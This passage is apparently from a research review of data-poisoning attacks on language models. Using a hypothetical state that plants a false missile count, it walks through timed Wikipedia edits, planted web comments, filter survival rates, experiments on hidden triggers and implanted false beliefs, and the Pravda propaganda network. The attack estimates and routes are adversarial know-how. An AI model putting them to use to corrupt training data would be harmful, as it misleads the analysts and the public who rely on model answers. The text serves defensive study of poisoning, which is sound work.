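Norland would gain little from this weakness, because the new owner of a domain can replace a picture but not its caption, and text collections such as Common Crawl store the pages themselves rather than links to them.

### Wikipedia as an entry point

The second weakness is more relevant to a false missile count. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, and a published copy that includes a false edit keeps it even if a volunteer reverses the edit minutes later.

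In 2022, the process that copies Wikipedia was so regular that Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach an article. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From these two measurements, and without editing Wikipedia themselves, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would get into the English copy. Their cautious assumptions about when the process reached each article lower the estimate, but they ignored account bans and limits on rapid editing, which raises it.

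The 6.5% figure means that a single timed edit to one article has roughly a one-in-fifteen chance of getting into a given copy of Wikipedia. An attacker would have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of the articles in that copy. Hershkovitz describes the figure as empirical evidence that attackers can poison 6–7% of Wikipedia's tokens, but Carlini and colleagues counted articles, and changing "400" to "40" alters only one number in an article.

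The estimate is also a poor guide to edits that nobody notices, because the researchers could measure the time to reversal only for edits that were reversed. Norland would change one number on a secret subject to another plausible one. That edit might stay up for months, in which case Norland wouldn't need to time it.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Training sets for languages other than English also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so Norland might do better to edit the Wikipedia in its neighbour's language.

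The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back while trusted editors correct it. By their figures, editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. In January 2026 it decided to publish copies monthly instead of twice a month, according to its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, so the schedule that NSA describes is out of date. Whatever the reason, the change gives an attacker fewer chances each year, but it does not by itself give editors more time to check an edit before the next copy.

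Planted text could still reach training sets even if the official copies of Wikipedia were protected. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, notes that Wikipedia text may reach training sets more often through larger collections such as Common Crawl than through the official copies.

Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training data than it once did. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. These shares use different units, and developers may give Wikipedia extra weight, but most documents now come from elsewhere on the web.

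### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues therefore studied reader comments, which let an adversary put text on many sites it doesn't own. They estimated the three probabilities in their formula separately:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number in the estimate is the share of pages that accept text from outsiders. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

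The second is the chance that extraction, which turns a page into plain text, keeps the planted text. The researchers replaced real comments in the saved pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and the extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The third is the chance that the page survives filtering. The rules for length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, the English filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Overall, 5.5% of pages passed all three stages.

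About one attempt in 740 (0.13%) succeeds. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 surviving documents because researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had used that many to plant a triggered behaviour. At a survival rate of 0.13%, reaching that target would take roughly 190,000 pages (about 167,000 at 0.15%). Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section. Extraction would keep the comment on about 4,500 of those, and 250 would pass the filters. An adversary that can avoid pages without comment sections would therefore need to post far fewer than 190,000 comments.

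But in a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. An adversary limited to those pages would need about 820,000 attempts instead of 190,000. An adversary willing to create accounts would need somewhere between the two.

The wording of a comment seems to matter less than the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not get through significantly more often. This makes sense if the filters mostly evaluate the rest of the page. Removing duplicate documents also made no difference, perhaps because each planted comment was on a different page. Near-identical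 comments may therefore survive a step that would remove identical articles.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This shows how much of the web is exposed, but no adversary could plant that much, because it would have to try to post on every page in the crawl. About 73 million pages would have comments in a crawl the size of August 2026's. A planted comment is also only a few dozen words on someone else's page, so its share of the text is much smaller than its share of the documents.

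### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found no text ads in more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages saved by Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl doesn't run the scripts that load ads. Automated advertising might otherwise be an even easier route for planting text, since anyone can pay to place an ad on thousands of sites without each owner's approval.

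Some crawlers run a page's scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 76% of them showed the ad in a separate frame whose content does not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but none of it came from advertisers, only from Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

This result applies only to ads that advertising networks place automatically. The study left out sponsored articles, which a publisher puts on its own page like any other article. Norland could pay for one, but the publisher would have a chance to refuse.

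### What automated rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This could remove planted text, so Graf and colleagues tested it on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived rewriting |
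| --- | --- |
| Random characters, meant to make a model produce nonsense | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word, meant to make a model reveal its instructions | 1.0% |
| A trigger phrase for unsafe answers | 6.7% |
| The unsafe answers themselves | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing replaces the exact characters that crude poison depends on, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a planted claim. The rewriting model was not instructed to check whether anything was true, so "Norland has around 40 missiles" would probably survive in a more polished form.

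If a developer rewrote every page and discarded the originals, this loss would reduce the inclusion estimate from 0.13% to about 0.09% and raise the number of attempts from 190,000 to about 285,000. That is a modest obstacle for an adversary that can automate its comments. If the developer kept both versions, the training set might contain the claim twice in different words.

### What the simulation leaves out

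Graf and colleagues tested posting comments only on WordPress sites that they ran themselves, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. Their test sites used default settings that allowed anonymous comments. Real sites may have spam filters, limits on how often someone can post, or moderators who delete comments. The researchers acknowledge that hidden protections against bots could make their 3.4% estimate too high.

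The calculation also assumes that a crawler visits after the comment appears. Graf and colleagues inserted text into pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so they measured whether extraction would keep a comment, but not whether the crawler would return to collect it. If moderators deleted half of the comments and the crawler returned to only half of the pages in time, the number of attempts needed would rise from 190,000 to 760,000. Both fractions are illustrative, because the study measured neither rate.

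Graf and colleagues used the filters from Dolma 3, which keep only English text. They suggest that an adversary could more easily saturate the web in a language with less text online, but did not test other languages.

### Planted text in real datasets

Other filters give very different results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied text that opponents of AI companies publish to disrupt crawling and training. Its sources included Poison Fountain, a service that generates fluent text and code with deliberate errors, and Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-made pages. Their pages take the same route toward a training set as Norland's blogs, though neither source is state propaganda.

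Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text and a sample of ordinary pages from Common Crawl through reconstructions of three public sets of filters. The last column below replaces Graf and colleagues' 5.5% with the survival rate for ordinary pages. This calculation is rough because pages with comments may differ from ordinary ones.

| Filters | Poison Fountain text kept | Ordinary pages kept | Pages to attempt for 250 surviving comments |
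| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | about 67,000 |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | about 118,000 |
| DCLM-baseline, from *DataComp-LM* | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 5 million |

The DCLM-baseline figure is especially uncertain because 0.2% of the 1,904 ordinary pages is only about four pages. Still, the choice of filters clearly matters much more than the difference between 0.13% and 0.15%.

None of the filters removed text because it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked 158 Poison Fountain text documents by hand and found errors in 110 of them. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. On its own, DCLM-baseline's quality classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Other steps must therefore have removed most of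 the Poison Fountain text.

Closed comment sections and moderators can't block articles that Norland posts on its own blogs. If those articles passed the filters as often as Poison Fountain's text, then for 250 to remain, crawlers would need to save about 500 under C4's filters, 1,900 under FineWeb's or 250,000 under DCLM-baseline's. Ordinary blog prose could pass the filters more often or less often, since Poison Fountain's text mostly imitates technical documentation.

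Getting crawlers to save the pages is a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues checked eight public sites that Reddit users had identified as serving this kind of text. Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 had saved 564 distinct documents from three of the sites and none from the other five. One of those five blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text only in a browser. Poison Fountain itself accounted for 14 of the documents. The tools' developers ran all three sites that had pages saved, so this is weak evidence about what happens when other website owners use the tools.

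The researchers then searched part of FineWeb for planted text. Common Crawl had saved 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze in two 2025 crawls, and one of them was in the finished dataset, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. The reconstructed FineWeb filters kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to survive. One page is too few to estimate a rate, but it confirms that text published to disrupt AI training can reach a released training set. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports early evidence that pro-Kremlin propaganda can too.

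The figure of 190,000 attempts could be far too high or far too low for a commercial model. The required number varies by a factor of about 75 across the three public sets of filters alone. Companies that keep their filters private may exclude comments, favour trusted publishers or check sources in ways that open projects don't, and their own crawlers may visit different pages.

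## Training experiments with planted text

Getting a page into the training set helps Norland only if the model learns the false figure. Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 documents from an experiment on triggers, but Norland's plan doesn't use a trigger. Researchers have studied both kinds of poisoning by training models on text they poisoned themselves. Very little text is needed to plant a trigger, but it is much less certain how much is needed to teach a model a false claim.

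### Installing a hidden trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained larger models on more text, as developers normally do, so their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

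Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the change with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

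The same 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, worked on both the smallest model and the largest. They made up 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% of the set for the largest, which had 13 billion. If the attack had required a constant share of the data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

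In other settings, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share varied from 0.1% to 5%.

They then taught the same trick to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the service that lets customers train it on their own examples. The trigger worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula that they fitted to these runs shows how little the clean data mattered:

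success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The formula predicts that a success rate of 80% requires about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 37 in a set of 100,000. The actual runs needed more, so the formula is better for estimating how slowly the required number grows than for estimating the number itself.

### Why 250 pages may not change a belief

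Researchers in this field say that a model "believes" a claim if it consistently prefers that claim to the alternatives. The trigger result does not show that 250 web pages could change a model's beliefs, although people have often read it that way, because a trigger has an advantage that a false claim lacks.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a trained model produces each continuation as often as it appeared in training. If F documents contain the planted continuation and T documents contain a different one, then

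P(planted) = F / (F + T)

A well-chosen trigger appears only in the planted documents, so T is zero and the probability is 100%, however much other text the developer collects. For Norland's claim, T is the number of documents that give the true figure. With 250 false documents and 1,000 true ones, the model would output "40" a fifth of the time. If the developer doubled the dataset and collected another 1,000 true documents, the rate would fall to a ninth, and Norland would have to plant twice as many false documents to bring it back to a fifth.

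Real models don't copy frequencies this closely, because they also draw on related knowledge. But the calculation shows why extra text can dilute a false claim without diluting a trigger. In the calculation, this difference disappears when T is close to zero, as it may be in a data void. A model might then learn a false claim from very few documents, much as it learns a trigger.

Gibberish is also easy to teach, since all 250 documents demonstrated the same simple behaviour. A false missile count is useful to Norland only if the model gives it in response to questions worded in many ways. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more data. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish how many pages would change a model's belief.

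### False claims in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested planted false claims in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. Three of their four attacks used a planted trigger, while the fourth used false claims meant to appear in answers to ordinary questions.

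For this attack, the researchers chose 50 product comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as the lengths of the Nile and the Yangtze. They always planted the wrong answer for the factual comparisons. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, 40 for training and 10 for testing. The poisoned documents were invented conversations in which an assistant gave the planted answer. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative.

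The planted beliefs still had a measurable effect after post-training. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller, at 121,500 square miles to California's 126,500. Texas is actually much larger. But a "measurable effect" means only that the poisoned models differed from clean ones, not that they usually gave the false answer.

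In the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3, a share of 0.1% would be about 12 million articles of 500 tokens each. The study doesn't show whether poisoning a large model would take that much text, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, so the effects of share and count can't be separated.

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by inserting false medical information into The Pile, a popular public training set. They reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*) that even a small amount of false information could produce a model that endangered patients.

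Alber and colleagues poisoned text about some medical terms and left other terms alone as controls. They also counted how often each term appeared in the original dataset. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A false claim about an obscure medicine would therefore have much less competing text than one about strokes, even though both belong to a field with an enormous literature. False claims about military secrets would probably also have little competing text.

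Graf and colleagues tested smaller doses. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and planted text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen company, trained on 40 and kept 20 for testing. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often a model preferred an answer that favoured the chosen company over the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time before post-training.

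At the highest dose, this rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points in models of every size. At the lowest dose, it rose by 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. This is odd if the share of poison determines the effect, since the share was the same. But Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share gave a larger model more poison in total. Multiplying the share by the size of the training set gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens:

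| Model size (parameters) | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Increase before post-training | Increase after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

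In these small models, the number of poisoned tokens predicted the effect better than their share of the training data did. Before post-training, models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens showed similar effects, even when the share differed by a factor of ten. The other model sizes roughly fit this pattern. The effect grew from 3 points at 26,000 poisoned tokens to about 18 points at 2.6 million, then leveled off near 20.

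This is arithmetic on published averages, and Graf and colleagues did not design their experiment to compare count with share. Model size changed along with the amount of text, and larger models may learn faster. The training data may also have contained few direct statements that Airbus is better than Boeing, so little of it would have contradicted the planted claims.

All of the poison for each pair also came from the same 40 short texts. For the largest model, each text was repeated hundreds of times at the lowest dose and more than 20,000 times at the highest. Norland could perhaps repeat a comment that often on different pages, but a developer's software would remove most copies of a repeated article. A preference between two companies also differs from a false statement of fact, because a model can favour Boeing without asserting anything untrue.

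### False claims in existing models

Pretraining is expensive, so other researchers start with a finished model and train it further. They can then test larger models and more claims, but the planted text has an advantage because it comes last in training and is usually highly concentrated.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, using only text about the facts they were testing. These facts concerned 52 subjects, such as hockey equipment and the chemical elements. They wrote a true and a false version of each fact, for example that hockey players hit a puck or a ball, and presented both as news, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other kinds of text. The false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training data.

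They measured a model's preference as the difference between two logarithms:

ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

If a model gives "puck" a probability of 20% and "ball" 10%, the difference in natural log probability is 0.69. If further training changes these probabilities to 10% and 40%, the difference becomes −1.39, and the false answer, "ball", is now more likely.

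The models' written answers changed as follows:

| Share of false text about the tested facts | False answers |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract claims that poisoning 50% to 100% of the text flips more than 55% of answers, but its results support this only for 90% and 100%. When half of the text was false, the models gave the false answer only about a third of the time, probably partly because of what they had learned in their original training.

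The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% for most doses. The models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one instead of becoming less certain. This makes the false answers harder for the neighbour's analyst to catch, because a hesitant answer might have prompted a check.

When all of the text was false, a visible shift took about 1,000 training steps, or about a million tokens at 1,024 tokens per step (20,000 per subject). (The paper reports 100,000 tokens in total, which doesn't match its settings.) An existing model can therefore learn a false claim quickly if nothing in the new training text contradicts it.

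But the training damaged the models. Their scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, and the later versions justified false answers with repetitive loops and fragments. The paper claims that overall performance didn't suffer, but a developer would probably notice these problems. No developer would update a model only on text about 52 subjects, so the percentages are more useful for comparing doses than for predicting what one propaganda campaign could do.

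In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used more varied text and started with a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters and was already post-trained. They wanted to know whether developers could deliberately change a model's factual beliefs as a safety tool, but their method also shows what an adversary might achieve.

For each of 24 false claims, the researchers described an imaginary world in which the claim was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers trained the Meta model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim had about 20 million tokens of supporting text. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model.

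The researchers also tried using fewer documents, and the false claims typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, the model gave mostly false answers to direct questions about the more plausible claims. Some of these documents may have been unnecessary, because the plausible claims took hold about as well when the researchers trained on a smaller set and repeated it.

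Slocum and colleagues then examined how far each claim had spread through the model's answers. One claim was that bakers cook cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The altered model used the higher temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven. It could also use the claim when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, even though the question didn't mention temperature. Similarly, a model that had learned Norland's figure might underestimate how many interceptors the neighbour needs, even if the analyst never asked how many missiles Norland has.

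Challenging the model often failed to correct it. Telling it that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles reduced the false answers only slightly. When a second model argued against the planted claims for four turns, the altered model defended most of them with details from the imaginary world. In a separate test, giving Qwen3-32B, a model built for longer reasoning, more time to think also made little difference. An analyst who questions a wrong answer may therefore get a more detailed defence of it.

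### 200,000 documents or a few thousand

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. If planting a false claim takes 0.001% of the training text, the lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested, Norland has to get 100 million tokens into the training set, or 200,000 documents of 500 tokens each. If it takes a fixed number of documents instead, such as the 2,000 to 10,000 in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, Norland needs only 1% to 5% as many.

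The gap widens as datasets grow. If the developer moves to 20 trillion tokens, Norland would need 400,000 documents if the required share stays constant, but still only 2,000 if the required count does. Larger training sets would protect against Norland in the first case and give it more places to plant text in the second. At the 0.13% inclusion rate for comments, getting 200,000 documents through the pipeline would take about 150 million attempts, and getting 2,000 through would take about 1.5 million. An adversary would also find it harder to hide 200,000 documents about one country's missiles than 2,000.

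Some evidence suggests that the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues' models reached nearly the full effect at about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, within the range of 1 million to 5 million that Slocum and colleagues found. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one study measured brand preferences in tiny models and the other measured factual answers in a large one.

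Neither experiment supports an exact number for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. At a share of 0.001%, Graf and colleagues' largest model moved only 11 points towards the chosen company, and most of that shift disappeared after post-training. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, half of the new training documents supported the claim, and those documents came at the very end of training. Norland's pages would be scattered among billions of others, and months of training on unrelated text would follow many of them.

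Souly and colleagues inserted the poison for the German trigger at three points in Pythia's pretraining. Planting the trigger took about the same amount of poison each time, however much clean text had come before. Clean text that came afterwards slowly weakened the trigger. If false claims behave the same way, those planted early in training may fade as it continues.

The planted text's share of all text on its topic may be the most relevant measure. Suppose that 50 pages in the corpus correctly give Norland's stock as 400 missiles, and Norland gets 500 pages with a false figure past the filters. The false pages then outnumber the correct ones ten to one, though they make up only 0.0000025% of the 10 trillion tokens. On a subject that newspapers cover every day, 500 planted pages would barely matter.

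Churina and colleagues provide the most direct support for this view, because they varied the balance of true and false text about the same facts, but they didn't surround that text with a large corpus. To settle the question, researchers would have to keep the number of false documents constant while separately varying the number of true documents and the amount of unrelated text, which none of these studies did.

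### Plausibility and contradicting text

Some false claims are much easier to plant than others. Slocum and colleagues compared four kinds:

- events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- false versions of recent events that the training data did cover
- technical claims that sound reasonable but are wrong, such as concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
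- claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity

Claims about events were the easiest to plant and the hardest to dislodge. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge took more documents to plant, and models often stopped asserting them when questioned. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

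The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer when choosing between the true and false versions. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of a claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

The claim that Norland has 40 missiles would probably be easy to train into a model. It is consistent with physics and history, and a model with little information on the subject would have learned little that favors 400 instead. A claim that Norland had no army would probably be harder to train in, because it would conflict with thousands of ordinary news reports.

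For the newest events, the researchers had picked surprising ones, so the original model often gave the false version a higher probability before any training. Part of the apparent success on these claims therefore came from the model's initial guess. Norland could also benefit if its lie matches what a model would guess without training.

By contrast, Churina and colleagues found that common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised facts or facts tied to a date. Well-known facts might be expected to be harder to overwrite, because the original training data contains so many copies of them. But the further training included no outside text to reinforce those facts, so the result doesn't show that a false claim about Paris would outweigh all the accurate text about it on the web.

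Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and each version instilled the false claims in the model about equally well. Stating the claims clearly and consistently across documents had a larger effect, while adding realistic details had little. More varied documents didn't make the model more likely to repeat a claim when asked about it directly, but they made it more likely to apply the claim in other tasks.

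This suggests that a defence ministry can't rely on a model to discount unknown blogs as a trained analyst would. However, the experiment bypassed the developer's filters, which may favour established publishers before training starts.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for traces of the false claims inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers the model computes while reading them. The classifier picked out most of the planted claims, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The claims that are easiest for an adversary to plant may therefore also be the hardest to find by inspecting the model.

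### What survives post-training

A false claim planted in pretraining has to survive the developer's later work on the model. The experiments differ in whether they tested this:

| Study | Starting point | Largest model (parameters) | Post-training after the poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | From scratch | 7 billion | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues | From scratch in the main runs | 13 billion | Only in a side test |
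| Graf and colleagues | From scratch | 1.3 billion | Yes |
| Churina and colleagues | Existing model | 7 billion | No |
| Slocum and colleagues | Existing assistant | 70 billion | No, the poison came last |

Graf and colleagues then trained their poisoned models on unpoisoned examples of chat and safe behaviour. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's earlier effect, the 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the largest kept 14%. The share was sometimes higher at lower doses. For example, the largest model kept about a fifth at 0.001%.

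These remainders are very small. In the largest model, the preference for the chosen company rose by 2 to 3 points at all three doses. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences this small could easily be noise.

The format of the planted text also mattered. The results above come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the effect was still about as strong before post-training, but after post-training it almost vanished in the two largest models, with changes of +0.1 and −0.3 points. Norland's articles would look more like this unlabelled text than like a chat transcript.

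Zhang, Rando and colleagues got a more worrying result with a larger dose of planted text, written as conversations. The planted beliefs still had a measurable effect after two rounds of post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies also used different post-training data and different claims, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result.

Planted triggers don't always survive later training. In Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiments, a trigger that made the model produce gibberish lasted through post-training even when the poison was 0.001% of the data, but a trigger meant to make it answer harmful requests did not last. After Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the trigger for switching to German almost stopped working. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the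 trigger.

The developer's job was easy in that side test because the new examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about Norland's figure has no reason to write examples that correct it, though general training in caution might still help.

It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. Graf and colleagues' larger models generally kept less of the planted preference. But Slocum and colleagues report that their method works as well or better on larger models, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden triggers survived safety training better in larger models. In both of these cases, researchers added the poison after pretraining. Graf and colleagues' experiments match the position of an adversary who can only publish web pages, but their largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

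### The gap to frontier models

The largest model that any of these studies pretrained on poisoned text had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The first stage of Olmo 3's training alone used about 23 times as much text. Souly and colleagues' result held as the training data grew more than 20-fold, which gives some reason to expect it to hold with even more data. But they measured whether models produced gibberish after a trigger, and there is no comparable series of runs for false claims.

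Slocum and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model is closer in size to the models people use. But the researchers trained it on one false claim at a time, after it had already learned about the world from clean data. They caution that the results may not apply to more capable systems. A stronger model might detect that a claim conflicts with something else it has learned, or it might need fewer documents to learn the claim.

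None of these studies planted a false claim in the pretraining data of a frontier model and then put that model through a commercial developer's full post-training. A large developer could run a cheaper version of this test by adding a harmless invented fact, such as the population of a village that doesn't exist, to a training run it had already planned. Varying the number of documents and checking the finished assistant's answers would show how many documents a claim needs before the assistant repeats it when nothing contradicts it, which is close to Norland's situation. To measure the effect of contradicting text, the developer would also have to plant a second population figure and vary how often each one appeared.

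## The Pravda network in web archives and chatbot answers

The researchers in these training experiments put their own false claims directly into the data, while the Pravda network's operators, like Norland, can only publish web pages and wait. Investigators have found the network's articles in Common Crawl and among the sources chatbots cite, but they have not shown that any model learned a false claim from them.

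### A network of copied articles

VIGINUM, France's agency for monitoring foreign disinformation campaigns, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 connected websites, the oldest from 2013. Most of them carried news for places in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion. In June 2023, five sites with "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses began publishing for readers in France, Germany, Poland, Spain, Britain and the United States.

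The sites only republish material from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, using software to translate the text where necessary. One French article mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column". The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea that VIGINUM had already named. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*, VIGINUM also found technical similarities between the sites and Inforos, a network that the US government believes Russian military intelligence runs. Shared technology is weak evidence of who directs or pays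 for Pravda.

The network has since spread well beyond Europe. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by a US nonprofit, counts 97 sites, including ones for Cameroon, Basque speakers, NATO and the French president. The researchers estimated the network's output by counting articles on ten randomly chosen sites for 48 hours each:

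213.4 articles per site × 97 sites ≈ 20,700 articles every 48 hours

That is almost 3.8 million articles a year. (The report gives 20,273 and "more than 3.6 million", apparently because of a small slip in the multiplication.)

The estimate is rough, because one Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. The sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) gives 3.6 million articles as the total for 2024, although the sample comes from January and February 2025. According to Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, estimated that the network published about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million for the year, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

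Many of these articles have nothing to do with a false claim. When the American Sunlight Project looked at 100 articles that the US site published on one day, 20 were about an air accident in Washington. NewsGuard has identified 207 false claims on the sites, and its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reports an average of about 18,000 articles for each, but that figure seems to be the network's whole annual output divided by 207. The number of articles behind each claim is unknown and probably varies a great deal.

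### Whether the network is aimed at AI models

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience is software, and it coined the term "LLM grooming" for this. Hardly anyone reads the sites. The U.S. site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, pictures overlap other parts of the page, and scrolling sometimes fails. The project also notes that the first Pravda domain was registered in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

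The timing is weak evidence, because very similar sites that copied content for Ukrainian cities were already running in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The poor design may only show that the sites are cheap to make. It is harder to explain why the operators would publish millions of articles that few people read, but they may hope to reach people through other websites.

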